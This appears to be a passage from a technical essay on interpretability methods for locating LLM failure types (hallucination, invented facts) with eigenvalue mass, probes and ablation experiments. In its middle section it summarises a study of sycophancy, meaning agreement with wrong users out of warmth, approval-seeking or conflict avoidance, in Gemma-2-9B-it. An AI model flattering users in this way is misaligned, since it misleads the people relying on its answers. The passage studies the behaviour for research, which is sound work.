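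Length is harder to control for when the failure type determines it. In the study of geometric metrics, incoherent answers repeated the same sentence with different numbers, and incomplete answers broke off early. The hidden score had an AUC of 0.03 for incoherence, so it was almost always lower for incoherent answers than for others, while the entropy of the same token vectors had an AUC of 1.00. For incomplete answers, the AUCs were 0.83 for the hidden score and 0.39 for the entropy. The two measures moved in opposite directions, although both are supposed to describe how diffuse an answer's representation is. They may partly reflect length and repetition.

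When each answer is represented by one averaged vector, short answers tend to have more energy in weak directions, because an average over ten tokens retains more of the random variation between tokens than an average over a hundred. Comparing only answers of similar length, or averaging a fixed number of tokens from each, removes most of this difference. If a failure type consists of answers that break off early, matching cannot fully separate the effect of the failure from the effect of length.

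### Shuffled labels and random subspaces

Two matched sets will rarely have exactly the same mass. Shuffling the labels shows how large a difference arises by chance, but the shuffle has to preserve the matching. Houghton and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish noun uses from verb uses after removing the direction that all nouns and verbs share. The probe was right 94 per cent of the time in Pythia-1.4B, compared with 50 per cent after they shuffled the labels within each word. The shuffle did not change how many noun and verb labels each word had, so differences between words could not account for the gap.

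Swapping the labels of failed and correct answers only within pairs also keeps a difference in topic from looking like an effect of failure. Shuffling across all questions would give every artificial set the same mixture of topics, even if the real sets had different mixtures. Labels cannot be swapped this way between two failure types that never occur on the same question, but one can still compute how much each type's mass exceeds that of its matched correct answers and compare the two excesses.

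Rotating a set of activations leaves its mass unchanged, so random orientations can serve as a baseline for overlap but not for mass. Houghton and colleagues compared each overlap with those of 200 random subspaces of the same dimension. The ratio to this baseline cannot replace the overlap itself, because overlaps of very different sizes can have similar ratios. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap between the word parts and the noun–verb direction was about 11 times the random level but only 0.0055, with more than 99 per cent of the word parts' squared length outside that direction. The remainder specific to each combination had an overlap of 0.209 with the other two parts, which was about ten times the random level and large enough to matter.

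They also had to keep random variation between contexts from inflating the size of each part. They split the occurrences of each word in half, estimated every part in both halves, and took the dot product of the two estimates, so independent errors cancelled on average. In simulations where the true share of the remainder was 0.10, the estimate stayed at 0.10 even when they increased the noise fiftyfold.

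This calculation works for squared lengths but does not apply directly to the mass. A similar check is to take the eigenvectors from one half of the questions and measure the energy along them in the other half. Directions that reflect only a few odd answers will lose most of their energy. In the orthogonal example they lose all of it, because no direction in one half recurs in the other. The mass of 38 for 40 vectors would correctly describe the sample but would not show which directions new failures would use.

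### What a report of eigenvalue mass should state

- The model, the layer and the tokens that supply the activation vectors.
- The number of questions, answers and vectors for each failure type, with masses at equal sample sizes and the curve of mass against sample size.
- The aperture, the average squared length of the vectors, and the masses over a range of apertures.
- Any normalisation, and whether its scale comes from all types together or from each one separately.
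- The masses with and without the mean, and which mean was subtracted.
- Any coordinates removed or standardised.
- How the failure types compare in topic and answer length, and how the researchers matched them.
- The masses of the matched correct answers, and the differences that appear when labels are shuffled within questions.
- For overlap, the number of directions compared and the random level.

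## Whether a large eigenvalue mass shows where information is stored

Suppose invented facts still have a larger eigenvalue mass at layer 20 than their matched correct answers after every correction for sample size, scale and topic. This result alone would not show that layer 20 holds whatever makes the model invent facts. That conclusion combines four claims, and each can be true while the next is false.

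| Claim about a layer | Evidence it needs | How it can fail when the claim above it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The activations for a failure type fill many directions | Eigenvalue mass | – |
| A probe can read the failure label there | Probe accuracy on new questions | The extra directions vary with wording, and the label does not |
| The network uses what the probe reads | Removing or adding the directions during a run | Later layers ignore those directions |
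| The layer's own weights hold the knowledge | Changing only what this layer adds | An earlier layer wrote the information, or attention copied it from the prompt |

The mass is direct evidence for the first claim only.

### Reading a label from one direction

A probe can succeed with a single direction if the class means are further apart along it than the activations vary within each class. Suppose the activations of each class have a variance of 9 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the failures lie one unit from the correct answers, on average, in both. In the first direction the means are a third of a standard deviation apart, which gives an AUC of 0.59 if the activations are normally distributed. In the second they are ten standard deviations apart, and the AUC is practically 1. At α = 1, with each class centred on its own mean, the first direction adds 0.90 to the mass and the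 second adds 0.01, so the mass comes almost entirely from the direction that barely separates the classes.

Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, makes the relation exact. It compares the difference between the class averages, δ, with the covariance Σ within the classes. Its "shrinkage" version adds a multiple of the identity matrix to Σ to stabilise the estimate. If that multiple is α⁻², the classifier's weights are

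(Σ + α⁻²I)⁻¹δ = α²(I − C)δ,

where C is the conceptor of the centred classes. The classifier therefore applies NOT C to the difference, and relies most on the directions that C weights least. In the example, (I − C)δ has the coordinates 0.10 and 0.99. For a fixed δ, more variation within the classes raises the mass and can only make the label harder to read.

For hallucinations, one direction does seem to contain most of the information about the label. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) studied paired examples from three datasets in three models of about 7 billion parameters. A single shift between the averages accounted for most of the signal, and removing its direction reduced detection to chance. A plain logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.952 and did at least as well as twelve alternative designs.

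A classifier confined to one direction did worse than one with access to all of them, but shrinkage discriminant analysis closed about 73 per cent of the gap. Lee and colleagues conclude that elaborate probes mostly compensate for how hard it is to estimate a large covariance matrix. This is consistent with the formula, since a direction with no displacement can still help cancel noise along δ. A displacement adds at most one to the mass, so a signal of this kind could go unnoticed when comparing two masses near 200.

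### Strong and faint directions

The label's direction may have high or low variance. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (May 2026), report that concept directions tend to lie away from the high-variance directions in 17 models. For each of 27 concepts, they averaged the difference between the final-layer vectors of paired words, such as a country and its capital. They then added up the directions of the space from highest variance to lowest until these accounted for half of the concept direction's squared length. On average, this took directions holding 93 per cent of the variance, compared with 76 per cent for random vectors.

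The result is less uniform than the headline claim. By this measure, concepts lay further into the faint directions than random vectors did in 14 of the 17 models. There was hardly any difference in two Llama models, and the order reversed in OLMoE-1B-7B. On a second measure, concepts have the same sign in all 17 models, but random vectors also have that sign in the nine Qwen models for which the paper gives both values.

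Subtracting one word's vector from its partner's also cancels whatever the two share, so the subtraction alone could remove the strong directions. Acharya and colleagues checked this with linear probes and with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many rarely active features. Neither method subtracts pairs, and both gave directions that avoid high variance, though the researchers discarded the Gemma-2-9B probes because they mostly performed at chance.

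A more serious difficulty in applying this study to the eigenvalue mass is that it concerns the variance of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for each token, while the mass depends on the energy of the activations themselves. A direction can have low variance in the unembedding matrix and high energy in the activations, or the reverse. The study also leaves open whether abstract concepts such as honesty behave like pairs of words. It makes it plausible that a failure label lies in a low-energy direction, but doesn't show that such a label exists.

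There is some evidence that high-variance directions do carry part of the information about whether an answer is true. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* tested linear probes on four sets of up to 400 answers in three models. At the best layer, AUCs ranged from 0.904 to 1.000. On the three natural-language sets, the best layers were 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and 19 to 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Small neural networks improved on the linear probes' AUC by at most 0.01. On one of these three sets, the hidden states for true and false answers separated visibly along the two leading principal components in Llama and Qwen. However, all the answers came from the benchmarks, so the probes may partly detect the writing style of the false ones.

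The same study tested EigenScore, a log-determinant measure of how widely ten sampled continuations spread, and found AUCs between 0.433 and 0.529. These results are little evidence against measures of spread, because the test could hardly have produced AUCs far from chance. The model wrote the continuations from the prompt alone, and every prompt came with both a true and a false answer, so the two answers had the same score apart from sampling noise.

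In support of the mass, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that the quota tracked probe accuracy across layers in most of their comparisons. In the hallucination study, the distance between true and false answers and the spread within each group both grew with depth, but the distance grew faster. That pattern would raise both the mass and probe accuracy even if the counted directions held no information about the label. The quota could therefore help to shortlist layers for a probe without showing which directions the probe needs.

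### Readable and used

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by removing it while the model runs, which they call ablation. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) measures how far apart two kinds of text lie at each layer, relative to the spread within each kind. It covers seven concepts, including sentiment and negation, in 35 models. Separation often peaks at several layers, and some peaks are so low that ordinary peak detection misses them.

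In tests on 28 models, reported in the revised version of August 2026, ablating the concept's direction at those low peaks reduced separation by at least 20 percentage points in 98 per cent of cases. At layers far from any peak, it did so in 28 per cent of cases. A layer that separates a concept weakly can therefore have a large effect on how well later layers separate it, and choosing only the layer with the best probe would miss such a layer.

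Weak peaks pass about 1.7 times as often as distant layers when the threshold is 5 percentage points, and about 20 times as often when it is 50. Henry also points out that part of the test is circular, because removing the line between two averages necessarily removes their separation at that layer. Only the effect on later layers is informative. In a small test of behaviour, ablation changed next-token predictions in a way specific to the concept's direction in 27 of 28 models, but ablating at a peak had no more effect than ablating at matched control layers. There is thus fairly good evidence that weakly separated layers matter for geometry, but almost none that they matter for behaviour.

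A failed ablation is also hard to interpret. In Gemma 2, activation patching recovered the concept almost completely, but removing one direction had only a weak effect, apparently because the model spreads the concept over several directions. In older models such as Pythia and GPT-2, Henry found that ablation worked about equally well at any layer after the concept had formed, which makes it a poor test of where the concept is located.

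*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) comes closest to a test on failure types. It studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, in Gemma-2-9B-it. The model received 948 situations involving social pressure, each with a neutral prompt and with three personas: one that agreed out of warmth, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. For each persona, the researchers subtracted the neutral activation from the persona's activation in the same situation, then took the leading principal components of the differences.

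The three modes were furthest apart at layer 18, but removing these components there had little effect on the output. Removing them at layer 22 for warmth and at layer 26 for conflict avoidance disturbed next-token predictions about 80 times as much. Choosing the layer with the greatest separation would therefore have meant intervening too early.

Even the larger effects of removing components were small. At layer 22, no mode scored above 0.063 on Jain and colleagues' scale, where 0 means no more disruption than removing the same number of random directions and 1 means as much as setting the whole layer to zero. By contrast, adding eight components to a neutral run reproduced 98 per cent of the shift towards approval-seeking, 86 per cent of the shift towards warmth and 40 per cent of the shift towards conflict avoidance. The researchers conclude that the components are enough to produce a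 mode but that the model holds redundant copies.

Redundancy is a reasonable explanation, but the scale might produce low scores without it. Setting a whole layer to zero destroys nearly everything the model needs to predict the next token, so a mode could vanish and still score close to 0. The removal also applied only at the last token, so attention in later layers could retrieve the persona's instructions from the prompt again.

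### Carried forward or stored

Because the residual stream carries earlier additions forward, a peak in mass at layer 20 may consist largely of directions that layer 20 inherited.

The direction that separates two classes turns with depth, but it can do so without losing the earlier separation. Henry's companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), compares the separating direction at the start and end of each stretch of layers around a peak, for 17 concepts in 29 models. The average cosine was 0.285, which estimation error cannot explain because the measured noise floor was a cosine of 0.970. Later layers can produce a turn this large by adding to the original separation. If the class averages differ by one unit at layer 5 and later layers add 3.4 units at right angles to that difference, the cosine between the old and new directions falls to about 0.28, while the original unit is still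 there in full.

A conceptor computed from the updates h_ℓ − h_(ℓ−1), instead of from the residual stream h_ℓ, would describe what layer ℓ itself adds. Two ablations could then test whether layer 20, for example, adds the information or only carries it forward. The first removes a subspace from the residual stream after layer 20, and the second removes it only from layer 20's update. If the first changes the failures and the second does not, layer 20 only passed on information that was already in the residual stream.

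A layer can make an important update without storing the relevant knowledge in its weights. If a prompt states that the capital of an invented country is Tarn, and the model later answers "Tarn", attention at layer 20 may have copied the name from the prompt. In that case, the weights contain a way of copying but no fact about the country. The opposite error is also possible. If no test question draws on a fact stored in the weights, the activations will show no trace of it. Henry notes that metrics defined on the residual stream do not distinguish what attention adds from what the feed-forward networks add.

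Stronger evidence that a feed-forward network stores an answer would be that the answer appears in the network's output but not in its input, and that changing the network's weights changes this answer but not unrelated ones. None of these studies of concepts, hallucinations or sycophancy ran such a test. For invented facts, there may be no storage location to find. If a model invents a date because it never learned the real one, the error comes from missing knowledge, which isn't located in any particular layer.

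### Containment and disentanglement

Before removing a subspace, it helps to know whether it isolates the failure. Naowarat and colleagues define four measures for this. Two measure containment, the degree to which information about a concept lies inside a subspace and nowhere else. The other two measure disentanglement from a second concept. The table shows how they apply to a subspace for invented facts, with the question's topic as the second concept.

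| Measure | What to compute | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy in predicting "invented" from the subspace | As high as from the whole vector |
| Leakage | Accuracy in predicting "invented" from the rest | No better than always guessing the commoner label |
| Purity | Error in predicting topic from the subspace | As high as always guessing the commonest topic |
| Interference | Error in predicting topic from the rest | As low as from the whole vector |

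A good subspace has to meet all four conditions at once. The whole activation space, for example, has perfect retention and no leakage, but removing it also destroys all information about the topic. If inventions cluster in a few topics, the failure and the topic are entangled, so there may be no subspace that does well on every measure.

Measuring leakage with a conceptor requires a hard projection, for instance onto the eigenvectors with γ above one half. NOT C multiplies each direction by 1 − γ, which is small for strong directions but never zero. A linear probe can undo that scaling with larger weights, so in principle the label stays exactly as readable as before. Choosing one half as the cutoff brings back some of the arbitrariness that the soft weights avoided.

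Naowarat and colleagues also divide the data into three parts, one to find the subspace, one to train the probes and one to test them. The separate test data mattered because LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, guarantees no leakage on the data used to find its subspace but leaked on new data. In HuBERT, a speech model, several methods found well-contained subspaces for speech sounds, but none of the five methods contained speaker identity when tested on new speakers. Similarly, a subspace found for a failure type from a few dozen questions could fit those questions but fail on others.

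All four measures rely on probes, so the decisive test still has to change the model's activations as it answers.

### A deciding experiment

The experiment removes a failure type's own directions at one layer and compares the result with the removal of random directions.

1. Divide the questions into three groups, for finding the subspace, choosing the settings and testing.
2. Use the first group to find the directions that set one failure type apart from its matched correct answers, following the per-type procedure, and turn them into a projection P.
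3. In new runs, replace the activation h with h − P(h − μ), where μ is the average for correct answers, from the last prompt token onwards.
4. Repeat the runs with random subspaces in place of P.
5. Have someone who does not know which run produced each answer label it as this failure, another failure, a refusal or correct.

Step 3 starts at the last prompt token because a model predicts each token from the activation at the position before it. The wrong name becomes an input only after the model has produced it, so directions measured at the answer's own tokens may be a consequence of the mistake. It would be worth computing a second P from the token just before the answer.

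The random subspaces used for comparison need to be chosen as carefully as the real one. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, ablating a concept's direction reduced separation by 66.3 per cent on average, against 0.07 per cent for random directions. Part of this difference is expected, because a random direction in d dimensions contains on average only 1/d of any vector's squared length. Suppose activations in a 2,000-dimensional layer have energy 25 in each of 40 directions and none elsewhere. Ablating ten of those directions removes an energy of 250, but ablating ten random directions removes only about 5. The random ablation would therefore barely change the activations, whatever effect ablating the ten chosen directions had.

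A fair control removes random directions drawn from those the activations already use, each matched in energy to a direction removed in the experiment. The two removed parts then have equal eigenvalue mass at any aperture, so any remaining difference in the answers depends on which directions the experimenter removed.

The table gives hypothetical results for a model that invents facts on 30 per cent of the test questions. All figures are percentages of answers, and the model never refuses to answer.

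| Run | Invented facts | Contradictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Random directions | 29 | 11 | 60 |
| Own directions, outcome A | 15 | 10 | 75 |
| Own directions, outcome B | 20 | 25 | 55 |
| Own directions, outcome C | 30 | 10 | 60 |

Outcome A would be good evidence that the model uses these directions when it invents. In outcome B, inventions also become rarer, but contradictions replace them and some correct answers are lost, so the removal probably caused general damage. Outcome C could mean that the directions are unused or that the model has a second copy. It would help to decide if the directions were also added to runs that normally end in correct answers, as Jain and colleagues did with their neutral runs. If inventions then appear, the directions can at least produce the failure.

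Detecting a small effect requires many test questions. With 400 questions, a fall from 30 to 25 per cent in the share that produce inventions is a net change of 20 questions. If 40 questions stop producing inventions and 20 others start, the standard error of that change is about 8, so the result is only two to three standard errors from zero. A rare failure type would need a much larger test set.

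To test whether the eigenvalue mass shows where information is stored, researchers would have to repeat the experiment at every layer. They could then measure how much more removal reduces inventions than random removal does, and compare that effect with the mass and the average vector length at each layer. If the mass predicted the effect no better than length did, it would add nothing as a guide to location. The sycophancy results are a reason to expect some mismatch, because the modes separated best at least four layers before the layers where removing them had the most effect.
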